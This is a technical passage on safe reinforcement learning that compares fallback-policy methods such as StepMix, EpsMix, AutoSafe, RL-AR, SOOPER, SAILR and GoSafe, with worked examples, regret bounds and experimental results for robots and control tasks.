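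EpsMix limits only the expected reward averaged over the draw. If the draw picks the exploratory policy, the expected reward for that episode may be as low as 3. Saving up reward allows the same share of exploration, because five baseline episodes that each earn 0.5 more than required offset one exploratory episode that falls 2.5 short. EpsMix meets the stricter, episode-by-episode limit only because the expected reward is calculated before the draw. An engineer who rejects saving up because good episodes don't make up for a broken leg should reject EpsMix for the same reason. If the baseline policy never falls and the exploratory one falls in 10% of episodes, a robot that explores in one episode out of six will fall about ten times in 600 episodes. Randomising between policies therefore suits limits on revenue or energy use, but not hard safety rules.

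### A share of the steps

StepMix, the other algorithm, combines the two policies within an episode. It first computes an optimistic policy, the one it would run if there were no limit. It then builds a series of candidate policies, each of which follows the baseline policy for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, so $h = 0$ gives the optimistic policy and $h = H$ gives the baseline policy.

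StepMix computes a pessimistic value for every candidate and searches for the smallest $h$ that meets the limit. Here is an invented example with four-step episodes and a limit of 5.5.

| Baseline steps $h$ | Optimistic steps | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 3.0 |

The candidate with two baseline steps passes and the one with a single baseline step fails. StepMix mixes these two neighbours and gives the riskier one the weight

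$$\rho = \frac{\underline{V}^{h} - \gamma}{\underline{V}^{h} - \underline{V}^{h-1}} = \frac{5.6 - 5.5}{5.6 - 5.2} = 0.25$$

where $\underline{V}^{h}$ is the pessimistic value of the candidate with $h$ baseline steps and $\gamma$ is the limit. In the next episode, the baseline policy chooses the first action. At the second step, the optimistic policy chooses with probability 0.25 and the baseline policy otherwise. The optimistic policy then has the last two steps to itself. If no candidate passes, StepMix runs the baseline policy, and if the fully optimistic one passes, it runs that.

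StepMix mixes only neighbouring candidate policies, which differ at a single step, because choosing randomly between policies at several steps can produce behaviour that belongs to neither. Suppose one policy passes a pillar by going left twice and another by going right twice. If a robot chooses between them at random at each step, half its attempts go once in each direction and may end at the pillar. The values of the two original policies don't reflect this risk. When two policies differ at only one step, every episode unfolds as it would under one of them. Li and colleagues prove that the value of the mixture is then exactly the weighted average of the two policies' values.

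StepMix is therefore also equivalent to a random draw, but between two similar policies. In the example, the worse of the two still has an expected reward of at least 5.2, compared with 3 under EpsMix. The two algorithms also collect different data. StepMix explores in every episode here, but only towards the end and only from places the baseline policy reaches. EpsMix explores in fewer episodes, but from the first step. Under StepMix, the robot cannot reach a state that requires an unusual first step until the candidate with a single baseline step passes. StepMix then mixes that candidate with the fully optimistic one, so the optimistic policy sometimes chooses the first step.

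StepMix also has to estimate the baseline policy's value, and the wait can be long. Its pessimistic estimate subtracts, among other things, $22H^2\beta/n$ at every step, where $n$ counts visits to the state-action pair at that step and $\beta$ grows slowly with $n$. In the earlier example with 10 steps, 20 states and 2 actions, $\beta$ comes to about 408 for a 5% chance of failure. If the baseline policy earns 6 and the limit is 5.5, the subtractions must total less than 0.5:

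$$10 \times 22 \times 10^2 \times \frac{408}{n} < 0.5$$

With the published confidence ranges, this requires about 18 million visits, so StepMix must run at least 18 million baseline episodes, with no exploration, before it can begin to mix the two policies. After that, the learner's share grows smoothly.

### Why the price of safety is added

With high probability, StepMix meets the limit in every episode, and its regret is at most of the order

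$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,D\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2} + \frac{S}{\kappa}\right)$$

apart from logarithms, where $D$ is the baseline policy's shortfall and $\kappa$ the slack, as before. The theorem, from 2023, assumes finitely many states and actions and the same starting state in every episode. EpsMix has the same guarantee, with the random draw counted as part of the policy.

Only the first term grows with the number of episodes $K$, and it is the regret of a good algorithm for the problem without a limit. The slack appears only in the last term, so the regret added by a tight limit does not grow with $K$, unlike in DOPE's bound.

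The proof bounds the number of episodes in which StepMix runs anything other than the optimistic policy. The limit is a minimum on reward, which the learner is also trying to maximise. If the best policy earns 8 and the limit is 5.5, a policy close to the best clears the limit by about 2.5. Once the uncertainty is smaller than that gap, the optimistic policy passes the test and the limit no longer affects which policy StepMix runs.

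A separate safety cost is harder to handle because the best policy may use the whole safety budget, and then even a little remaining uncertainty rules it out. Li and colleagues attribute the larger regret of DOPE and OptPess-LP to their use of linear programming, but those algorithms also solve this harder problem. The StepMix results do not show that a collision limit can be met with only a fixed amount of added regret, however many episodes are run.

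The one-off loss can still be large. Li and colleagues describe it as matching the lower bound for conservative exploration up to a constant. In the running example, with $D = 2$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the last term is about 3.5 million, while the corresponding part of the lower bound is 64,000. Most of the gap comes from the part containing $S/\kappa$, which they leave out of their summary table.

StepMix and EpsMix were tested on small random problems, with ten runs each. The first problem had five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Both algorithms began with the baseline policy and converged to the best policy without violating the limit, EpsMix slightly faster. An algorithm without a limit also converged but broke the limit in early episodes. A stricter limit delayed both StepMix and EpsMix, and a better baseline policy helped them.

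The comparison on a problem with four states and two actions included DOPE and OptPess-LP, with the reward limit rewritten as a cost limit. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline policy but ended with much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, so leaving early does not guarantee efficient exploration. OptPess-LP never left the baseline policy. However, these problems are tiny and use only the measure of safety that StepMix was designed for.

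Li and colleagues also consider an engineer who has only recordings from an unknown policy. An offline learning method extracts a baseline policy from the recordings, which StepMix then uses as usual. The guarantee requires on the order of $H^5SA/\bar\kappa^2$ recorded episodes, where $\bar\kappa$ is half the gap between the recorded policy's value and the limit. In the running example, that is 64 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their small test problem, StepMix and EpsMix performed about as well as before with 5,000 recorded episodes.

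### A share of every action

When actions are numbers, such as a force or a steering angle, a controller can also average the two policies' actions. AutoSafe, the 2026 method of Cao and colleagues, executes

$$a_t = (1-w)\,a_t^{L} + w\,a_t^{F}$$

where $a_t^L$ is the learner's proposal, $a_t^F$ the fallback policy's action and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1. If the learner wants to push a cart with a force of 10 to the right and the fallback policy wants 2 to the left, a weight of 0.25 gives a push of 7 to the right.

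In principle, $w$ should be the smallest weight that keeps the risk acceptable. Cao and colleagues derive a formula for it. Let $\mu$ be the average safety margin of the learner's actions in a state, $\sigma$ their spread, and $m_F$ the margin of the fallback policy's action, all measured relative to the minimum acceptable margin. For a 5% risk, the learner needs $\mu - 1.645\sigma \ge 0$. If it falls short by an amount $d$, the smallest sufficient weight is

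$$w = \frac{d}{m_F + d}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $m_F = 0.3$, the shortfall is 0.0645 and the weight is 0.18. But a learner cannot reliably estimate $\sigma$ while it is still training, so AutoSafe uses a simpler rule that has the same general shape:

$$w = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

Here $m$ is the safety margin of the current state, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at the boundary. The sharpness $p$ determines how late the fallback policy steps in. A neural network, trained together with the learner's policy, sets $p$ for each state, between 1 and 25 in the experiments. The table shows the resulting weights.

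| Margin $m$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 5$ | $p = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At high sharpness, AutoSafe is almost an ordinary switch. At any sharpness, the fallback policy has full control at the boundary of the safe region, and the safety argument depends on this. The fallback policy is a simple feedback controller, and the safe region is an ellipsoid of states from which it can recover, according to a simplified model of the system. Training adjusts $p$ to increase reward, so the blend inside the region is tuned for performance as well as caution.

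### What blending does to exploration

A learner with continuous actions usually explores by adding random noise to them. Blending multiplies the noise by $1-w$, so its variance shrinks by the square:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_t) = (1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_t^{L})$$

At $w = 0.5$, a quarter of the variance is left, and at $w = 0.9$ only 1%. Cao and colleagues present this as an advantage because random actions near the boundary are dangerous, but it also suppresses exploration where the learner has the least experience. If the effect of an action is roughly linear, measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many steps at $w = 0.5$ than without blending, and a hundred times as many at $w = 0.9$. Randomly assigning a fraction $w$ of the steps to the fallback policy would instead take only two and ten times as many, because the learner's remaining steps would keep their full noise, though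 they would also keep their full risk.

Blending also narrows the range of possible actions. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1 and the fallback policy proposes 0.2. With a weight of 0.5 on each policy, the blended action can only fall between −0.4 and 0.6. If the manoeuvre that works best near the boundary needs an action of 0.9, the learner will never get data showing that it works there.

Even so, AutoSafe often learned more than a hard switch with the same fallback policy. Cao and colleagues compared the two on four simulated tasks with five runs each. The threshold $m_{\min}$ is the safety margin at which the fallback policy takes full control, so a higher value is more cautious.

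| Task | $m_{\min}$ | Return, AutoSafe | Return, hard switch | Violations, AutoSafe | Violations, hard switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | 0 | 478 | 385 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 0 | −131 | −124 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0 | 498 | 143 | 1.0 | 53.6 |
| Quadrotor | 0.5 | 741 | 18 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Four-legged robot | 0 | 3,485 | 1,559 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.5 | 2,015 | 1,881 | 0 | 0.2 |
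| Four-legged robot | 0.75 | 1,479 | 1,970 | 0 | 0 |

Blending showed by far the clearest gain on the quadrotor. On the glucose task, the hard switch did slightly better at every threshold. On the four-legged robot, the result depended on the threshold: AutoSafe was far ahead at 0, the difference at 0.5 was small compared with the variation between runs, and the hard switch was ahead at 0.75, possibly because a high threshold gives the fallback policy a large weight over much of the safe region and leaves the learner little control anywhere. The few violations at a threshold of 0 show that giving the fallback policy full control at the boundary can be slightly too late.

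Another experiment varied how much the two policies disagreed. The fallback policy always drove the cart back to the centre of the track, while the learner had to balance the pole at the centre, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. With a hard switch and an off-centre target, the fallback rate stopped decreasing after about 20,000 steps and the errors in the learner's value estimates grew rapidly. Cao and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the data and to interventions that block the learner's gradients. AutoSafe kept improving at all three targets. Its sharpness rose as the disagreement grew, so the fallback policy had less influence inside the safe region.

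AutoSafe was also trained on a real cart with a pole. A small onboard computer chose actions 50 times a second while a remote workstation updated the policy. Over three runs, the cart operated safely, its performance improved, and the average weight on the fallback policy fell. This test did not include a hard switch for comparison, so the main evidence that blending beats switching still comes from the simulations.

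### A weight learned from reward alone

AutoSafe ties the weight to a measured safety margin, whereas RL-AR, an earlier method, learns the whole weight with a neural network. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues introduced RL-AR in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024). It uses the same weighted sum of two actions, but its fallback policy plans ahead at each step, using an approximate model to find the best sequence of actions that stays within the safety limits and proposing the first one.

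The weight on this planner starts close to 1 in every state. Training then moves it towards the value with the highest estimated return, so the learner gains control in states where its actions look better. If the learner converges to a unique best policy and the planner's action differs from that policy's action, the best weight is 0 and the blend has no bias towards the planner.

The variance formula is the same, so RL-AR explores very little at first. With a starting weight of 0.95, for example, the executed actions keep only 0.25% of the learner's variance. RL-AR still learned the four simulated tasks that Tian and colleagues chose: two versions of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor, and a cart with a pole. In the first 100 training episodes, RL-AR did not fail on any task over five runs, while the same learning algorithm without the planner failed in an average of 19 to 99 episodes,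 depending on the task. After training, RL-AR's return was similar to that algorithm's on the cart and higher on the other three tasks.

The planner on its own had no failures either, so early safety depends on the quality of its model. When Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of a simulated patient, failures appeared only when both were at most three eighths of the values in the planner's model, and the planner's errors caused all of them. RL-AR eventually recovered because the learner could correct the planner's actions and take over more of the control. AutoSafe leaves less room for this correction, since a wrong fallback policy still has full control at the boundary.

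The drawback is that RL-AR has no mechanism to force the weight up when danger is near. Tian and colleagues expect the weight to stay high in rarely visited states because those states contribute little to training. But a neural network can generalise, so lowering the weight in familiar states may also lower it in unfamiliar ones.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with RL-AR, a method of this type. RL-AR averaged about 40 violations on the cart and more than 47,000 on the quadrotor, where AutoSafe had none. These figures may understate what RL-AR can do. On the glucose task, their version scored much lower than the unprotected algorithm (−384 against −155), but Tian and colleagues found that RL-AR did better than the same algorithm on a glucose task of the same design. Differences in the fallback policy or the tuning could explain this.

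### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle. The learner's action is to steer 20 degrees right, and the fallback policy's is to steer 20 degrees left. Either action avoids the obstacle, but any angle within 10 degrees of straight ahead leads to a crash. Blending the two actions with equal weights gives an angle of zero, so the car hits the obstacle.

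The steering angle is $20 - 40w$ degrees to the right, so every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a crash. As the car gets closer and the safety margin shrinks, the weight rises from 0 towards 1 and must pass through this range. Raising the safe policy's weight from 0 into this range therefore makes the car less safe.

The formula for the smallest sufficient weight doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions. Under that assumption, any blend of two safe actions is safe. Cao and colleagues also allow for small departures from linearity. If the linear approximation is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, an additional reserve of $2(1+1.645)\epsilon$, or about $5.3\epsilon$, is enough at a 5% risk. No such reserve helps the car, because its margin is positive for both actions but negative midway between them.

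AutoSafe's full handover at the boundary gives some protection against a bad blend. If the safe region accounts for the obstacle and the fallback policy can recover from anywhere inside it, the fallback policy steers the car away when a bad blend brings it to the boundary. The car may lose time but should not crash. In a simulated test, Cao and colleagues described an obstacle to the quadrotor as a set of flat walls, each of which keeps the quadrotor on one side, and updated them as it moved. RL-AR has no full handover, so it would have to learn from experience to avoid the dangerous weights.

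An engineer can check for the problem before training by simulating blends of the two policies' actions in the same state. If some blends fail where both original actions succeed, a monitor should test the blended action itself and execute the fallback policy's action whenever the blend fails. The engineer can also use two fallback policies, one for each side of the obstacle, and blend with the one closer to the learner's proposal. If the learner wants to steer 20 degrees to the right and the chosen fallback policy wants 15 degrees to the right, every blend passes the obstacle on the same side.

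## Directing exploration while the fallback policy stands by

Switching rules and blends limit what the learner may do, but most of them leave it to seek reward within those limits. This is often a poor way to widen the limits, because the data that would make a cautious rule more permissive may lie where there is little reward, and seeking reward alone does not direct the learner there.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) keeps the switch but also directs the learner's exploration. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the system and uses it to decide when to hand over to the fallback policy, to train the learner in simulation, and to send the learner to states that the model predicts poorly.

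### Reserving budget for the fallback policy

In the experiments, the model is a group of neural networks. SOOPER uses their average as its prediction and their disagreement $\sigma$ as its measure of uncertainty. The fallback policy comes from a simulator or recorded data, and the engineer makes it cautious.

Before each step, SOOPER forecasts the cost of taking the learner's proposed action once and following the fallback policy from then on. The forecast adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

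$$\bar{Q}_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\big) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The switching rule adds this forecast to the cost $C_t$ that the episode has already incurred, and compares the total with the safety budget $\xi$:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{L} & \text{if } C_t + \gamma^t\,\bar{Q}_c(s_t,a_t^{L}) < \xi \\ a_t^{F} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

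Suppose the budget is 10 and a car has incurred a cost of 6 when the learner proposes driving through a narrow gap. (All numbers here already include the discount.) Early in training the forecast is 5, of which 2 is expected cost and 3 is the penalty for uncertainty. The total is 11, so the fallback policy takes over. After more episodes the model predicts the gap better, so the penalty falls to 1, while the expected cost is still 2. The forecast is now 3 and the total 9, so the learner may drive through.

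The rule can let the learner into the gap even before the forecast improves. If the car arrives with a cost of only 4, the early forecast of 5 brings the total to 9. A threshold on the state alone would keep the learner out of the gap in every episode, but this rule lets it in whenever it has enough of its budget left, so it can escape the loop of avoidance described earlier.

The safety proof requires the fallback policy to keep control until the end of the episode after it takes over. This requirement does not appear in the formula, but an engineer who returns control earlier loses the guarantee. Each handover therefore limits learning, because the learner gets no more steps of its own in that episode.

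### Ending simulated episodes at the switch

SOOPER trains the learner inside the model, where a crash does no damage. A simulated episode ends at the step where the fallback policy would take over, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the fallback policy's return from there.

Suppose the route through the gap would earn a reward of 12 without intervention. On the real car, the learner earns 2 before the switch fires, and the fallback policy earns another 4. If simulated episodes continued past the switch, the learner would value the route at 12 and keep proposing it, although the car only ever earns 6. With early termination, the simulated route is worth at most 6, so the learner will avoid the switch only if a detour without a handover earns more. It will take a detour that earns 8, but if the best detour earns only 5, it will go through the gap and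 accept the handover.

The early ending also removes the constraint from the learner's problem, so any standard learning algorithm can solve the problem. When Wendl and colleagues left out the early ending, costs stayed high on a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated race car, because the learner got no signal during training that its plans would trigger the fallback policy. With early endings, costs fell and the fallback policy took over less and less often.

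In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) had already ended the learner's episodes at interventions, with a final reward of −1. In their algorithm, SAILR, the fallback policy then steers the real system to safety, but the learner's data don't include those steps. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner always does better by avoiding interventions.

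SAILR also has a different switching rule, which compares the risk of the learner's action with the fallback policy's own risk in the same state. Suppose the fallback policy would fail 30% of the time from a robot's current state, and the learner's action raises this to 32%. A 20% limit on total risk would force a handover that lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points. SAILR applies its threshold to that difference, so with a threshold of 5 points the learner keeps control.

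SOOPER and SAILR assign different rewards at the switch, which leads to different behaviour. Suppose one route earns 5 before a handover and the fallback policy then earns 4, while another route earns 7 with no handover. SOOPER values the first route at up to 9 and chooses it. SAILR applies a penalty of 1 for the handover, so it values the first route at 5 − 1 = 4 and chooses the second. SOOPER's choice is better if the fallback policy will always be available, but SAILR's is better if the learner will eventually have to act without it, a case that SAILR's guarantee covers.

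Wagener and colleagues prove that if the learning algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the shortened episodes, the learner's policy satisfies

$$V^{*} - V^{L} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

without the fallback policy, where $P$ is the probability that the switching rule would override the best policy at some point. The learner's risk is also at most $\varepsilon$ above the fallback policy's. The theorem needs few assumptions: failures are permanent and earn nothing, the fallback policy is safe from the starting state, and the switching rule meets some technical conditions.

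With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If $P$ is 5%, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 plus $\varepsilon$, but if $P$ is 50%, the bound is uninformative. More training reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $P$, which falls only if the switching rule becomes more permissive. SAILR can update its rule with new data, but Wendl and colleagues point out that its theory gives no conditions under which the interventions eventually stop.

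### Why seeking reward is not enough

Under a cautious switching rule, optimism about reward can leave the learner confined to too small a set of safe policies. The best policy may be excluded because its cost is uncertain, however optimistic the learner is about its reward. The learner needs data that lower the cost forecast, and it may have to collect them on a route it already knows to be mediocre.

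Suppose the race car has a familiar route with a reward of 6. A wide, empty stretch of track has a reward of only 5, but driving there would show how the tyres grip at speed. That knowledge would lower the predicted cost of a fast bend with a reward of 9, which the switching rule currently blocks. A learner that seeks only reward takes the familiar route every time and never reaches the bend.

SOOPER adds a bonus to the simulated reward at every step:

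$$\tilde{r}(s,a) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma(s,a)\|$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the reward with early termination. If the combined weight is 5 and the uncertainty along the empty stretch adds up to 0.4, that route is worth 5 + 2 = 7 and the learner goes there. Once the uncertainty has dropped to 0.1, the route is worth 5.5 and the learner loses interest. By then the bend may be open.

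Wendl and colleagues found that regret on the cart-pole task was lowest when the bonus had an intermediate weight. When the bonus was too small, the learner failed to expand the safe region, and when it was too large, the learner spent too many episodes exploring. The difference shrank as training went on.

For a fixed number of episodes, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) ignores the task's reward and runs whichever permitted policy is expected to pass through the most uncertain states. It then stops exploring and maximises that reward.

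ActSafe starts with at least one policy that the engineer knows to be safe and admits others by their similarity to it. If a permitted policy has a pessimistic cost $\bar{V}_c^{\pi'}$ and another policy's different actions could add at most $D(\pi,\pi')$, the second policy joins the set when

$$\bar{V}_c^{\pi'} + D(\pi,\pi') \le \xi$$

With a budget of 10 and a pessimistic cost of 6, policies up to a distance of 4 qualify. If exploration lowers the pessimistic cost to 4, the permitted distance grows to 6. Exploring for information can therefore enlarge the set of qualifying policies even if the new data contain no reward.

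Under smoothness assumptions like SOOPER's, ActSafe, developed by As and colleagues, provably stays safe and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. Their version for camera images did well on hard exploration tasks, with far fewer violations than other methods.

The guarantee does not cover reward during the first stage. If the car earns 2 per episode while exploring but could have earned 6 on its familiar route, it loses 2,000 in reward over 500 episodes. Someone who plans to teach the same car several tasks might accept this loss, because the model of how the car moves is useful for all of them. For a single task, much of the information may be irrelevant. SOOPER weighs its bonus against the task's reward from the first episode, so the learner has less reason to explore places that don't help with the task.

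### What SOOPER's theorems assume

DOPE's double optimism gave low regret and safety in every episode, but only for a table of states. Wendl and colleagues aim for the same combination in continuous systems. Their two theorems, from 2026, rest on the following assumptions:

1. The noise in the system's movements is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
2. Small changes in state or action have limited effects on the next state, the reward and the cost, and the engineer knows the limits.
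3. The dynamics are smooth in a precise sense (they lie in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a known bound on their complexity), and with high probability the model's range of plausible dynamics always contains the true ones.
4. The fallback policy stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its true expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. Its actions also contain some randomness.
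5. The best policy's expected cost is strictly below the budget.

The fourth assumption is hard to satisfy. A cautious policy that keeps to the middle of the road may be very safe there but handle a skid worse than the best policy would. In that case, SOOPER converges only to the best policy that the fallback policy can rescue at every step.

According to the first theorem, the expected cost will, with high probability, stay within the budget in every episode. The argument works for costs that build up predictably, but it appears to have a gap when accidents are rare and random. In the earlier example, each of the learner's actions has a 1% chance of causing a failure, and the fallback policy would be safe after any other outcome. Suppose a failure costs 1 and the budget is 0.02. Until a failure occurs, the cost so far is 0 and the forecast is 0.01, so SOOPER's rule lets the learner act at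 every step. Over 100 steps the expected cost is about 0.63, more than thirty times the budget.

The proof shows that at each step, given what has happened so far, switching to the fallback policy next would keep the expected cost within the budget. But after every step without an accident, the learner can take the same risk again, because the rule never counts risks that turned out well against the budget. One remedy is to subtract the expected cost each action adds, whatever the outcome. Two such actions would then use up the budget in the example. Until this is settled, an engineer whose main worry is a rare crash should not rely on tracking the cost incurred so far.

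The second theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes by the order of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most that the data from these episodes could reveal about the dynamics. Doubling $\Gamma$ makes the bound about 11 times larger. The average regret per episode is certain to shrink towards zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which holds for very smooth dynamics.

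The regret comes partly from ordinary learning and partly from the switching rule, which would at first override even the best policy because the model is uncertain. These overrides become rarer as the forecasts improve, since the best policy is safe. ActSafe and SAILR have guarantees only for the final policy, so SOOPER's bound adds a limit on regret during learning.

The constants hidden in the bound depend partly on the margin left in the budget when control passes from the best policy to the fallback policy. Halving the smallest such margin roughly quadruples the bound once the part that depends on it dominates. As with DOPE, this effect continues for as long as the learner trains.

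The proof also requires the fallback policy to be random. All the data after the switch come from this policy, so it must sometimes take the actions that the best policy would have chosen. The bound contains the factor $e^{D^2/2\sigma_F^2}$, where $D$ is the width of the range of actions and $\sigma_F$ is the spread of the fallback policy's actions. For actions between −1 and 1, this factor is about 3,000 with a spread of 0.5 and about $7 \times 10^{86}$ with a spread of 0.1. The bound gives no guarantee for a fallback policy with no randomness, such as one that always brakes in the same way.

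The theory also sets the weight $\lambda$ on uncertainty in the cost forecast:

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $d$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma_w$ the size of the noise, $\beta$ the width of the model's confidence range and $\bar{C}$ an upper bound on the cost per step. With a discount of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, $\beta = 2$ and $\bar{C} = 1$, the weight is 5,940. The car can enter the gap only if the penalty is below 3, which requires the uncertainty summed over the whole forecast to be less than about 0.0005. The predictions of neural networks will rarely agree that closely, so in practice the weight has to be tuned, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

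### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for learning under a safety budget. The five simulated tasks ranged from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. The fallback policies came from simulators with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length, and all methods started from the same policy on each task. Over five random seeds, SOOPER was the only method that met the safety budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it matched or outperformed the other methods that met the budget there. The budget was checked against averages, usually over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded it.

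SOOPER also learned to swing up the pole from small greyscale camera images, again staying within the budget and performing nearly optimally. In another test, the fallback policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task instead of a simulator. SOOPER stayed safe and collected more reward than the other methods.

The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. Its fallback policy came from a simulator based on simple physics. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy and stayed within the cost budget throughout, in all five runs. A second version took its fallback policy from about ten minutes of recorded driving and also improved safely. The cost of touching a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have touched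 tyres gently and still stayed within the budget.

A separate simulation tested whether the fallback policy can guide exploration as well as prevent accidents. The task was to find a goal half as large as the one the fallback policy had been trained on. SOOPER, whose learner started from that policy and whose switch fell back on it, learned the task quickly. SAILR's learner started from the same policy, but its switch fell back on a hand-written policy that braked the robot. It learned safely but more slowly. Two versions whose learners started from scratch failed to converge in 200 episodes, even though one of them used SOOPER's fallback policy. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the learner a good starting policy. The comparison between SOOPER and SAILR is harder to interpret, because the two methods differed in more than their fallback policies.

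In other experiments, SOOPER reached optimal performance from three fallback policies that differed in how cautious they were. A heavier penalty for uncertainty made it meet the safety budget more reliably with little loss of reward, while a lighter one allowed somewhat higher performance. SOOPER also stayed safe when random disturbances changed its actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the theory doesn't cover this kind of noise.

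### How far the permitted region can grow

An uncertainty bonus can only steer the learner toward states that the switching rule permits, so it cannot expand the permitted region indefinitely. For deterministic systems, the limit is the equilibrium that Yang, Zheng and Li describe, where the permitted region and the model can no longer improve each other.

Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, searches for it by alternating between two steps. It first finds the largest zone that is safe under every next state the model still considers possible. It then collects data in that zone and removes every next state that the data and the smoothness of the system rule out. Yang, Zheng and Li prove that repeating these steps never shrinks the zone or increases the model's uncertainty.

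The second calculation is harder than it looks. Suppose a robot's tilt changes by at most 2 degrees per centimetre of stride, and the model's possible tilts are the following.

| Stride | Possible tilts |
|---|---|
| 40 cm | 5 or 10 degrees |
| 41 cm | 6 or 12 degrees |
| 42 cm | 7 degrees |

The tilt at 40 cm must be 5 degrees, because the alternative, 10 degrees, does not fit the other two strides together. If it were 10 degrees, the tilt at 41 cm would have to be 12 degrees, since the other option there, 6 degrees, is too far from 10. But 12 degrees at 41 cm and 7 degrees at 42 cm cannot both be true, because they differ by 5 degrees over a single centimetre. Comparing 10 degrees with each of the other strides separately would not have ruled it out, because it is compatible with 12 degrees at 41 cm and with 7 degrees at 42 cm.

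Finding all such contradictions among thousands of states and actions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The practical version of the algorithm uses a faster test that misses some contradictions but removes only next states that really are impossible. Its final zone may therefore be smaller than the theoretical one. On classic control tasks, the algorithm expanded the zone without any violations and settled within a few rounds.

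The analysis assumes that the engineer can start the system in any state but cannot stop it partway through a task. Many real machines always start in the same place, which restricts the data further.

An engineer can use the equilibrium to decide when to stop rewarding exploration. If the model's uncertainty is low throughout the permitted region and the region has not grown for many episodes, a larger bonus will not help, and the engineer has to supply something new, such as a fallback policy that can recover from more situations. If uncertainty is still high in parts of the permitted region, the learner has not fully explored it, and a larger bonus may be worthwhile.

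### A guide trained before the task is known

SOOPER's fallback policy helped most when it had already learned something close to the task. Engineers do not always know the task in advance, though they may know what the machine must avoid. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case with a fallback policy trained to explore, called the safe guide, or SaGui.

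The guide trains in a laboratory or simulator where violations do no harm. It receives the safety costs but no task reward. Instead, it earns a reward for the distance between each state and the next, measured on features the engineer chooses, such as position. Yang, Simão and colleagues added this reward because random actions alone may not explore much. A robot that steers left and right at random can vary its actions widely and still hardly leave its starting point. A robot that drives in fast circles earns as much distance reward as one that covers new ground, but the guide also has to keep its actions varied.

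When training on the real task begins, the guide collects the first data safely. A second policy, the student, learns the task from these data. The student also learns to imitate the guide, with less emphasis on imitation as it becomes safer. The algorithm chooses between the two policies during training, so the guide remains the fallback policy while the student is unreliable.

The guide can be safe without observing the goal. Suppose a robot has to avoid a moving threat and reach a goal whose position changes from task to task. The guide observes only the positions of the robot and the threat, which is all it needs to avoid danger. The student also observes the goal. Yang, Simão and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the laboratory stays safe in the real task if both have the same actions, the laboratory's safety budget is no larger than the task's, and the information hidden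 from the guide does not affect future safety costs. The last condition fails if, for instance, some goals lie beside a staircase that the laboratory did not have.

In the experiments, students with a guide stayed within the safety constraint and solved the real task faster than learners that started from scratch or adapted an existing policy. One guide can also serve many students, so training it is easier to justify for a robot with many tasks.

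### Reaching a separate safe region

Gradual expansion cannot cross a gap between two safe regions, such as the gap that kept the robot in the earlier example from finding its stable 60 cm gait.

SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning controllers safely, explores only settings connected to its starting point. *GoSafe* (2021) extends it with backup policies. While exploring the region around that point, GoSafe learns which settings are safe from which states. It can then try a setting far outside the region while monitoring the system's state. If the state reaches the edge of what a known safe setting can handle, GoSafe switches to that setting.

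For the robot, this means trying the 60 cm gait directly. Suppose earlier trials have shown that the 40 cm gait can recover from any tilt up to 10 degrees. GoSafe starts the 60 cm gait and switches back to the 40 cm gait if the tilt gets close to 10 degrees. If the robot completes the trial without switching, 60 cm becomes a new safe starting point, and gradual expansion can continue from there to 59 and 61 cm.

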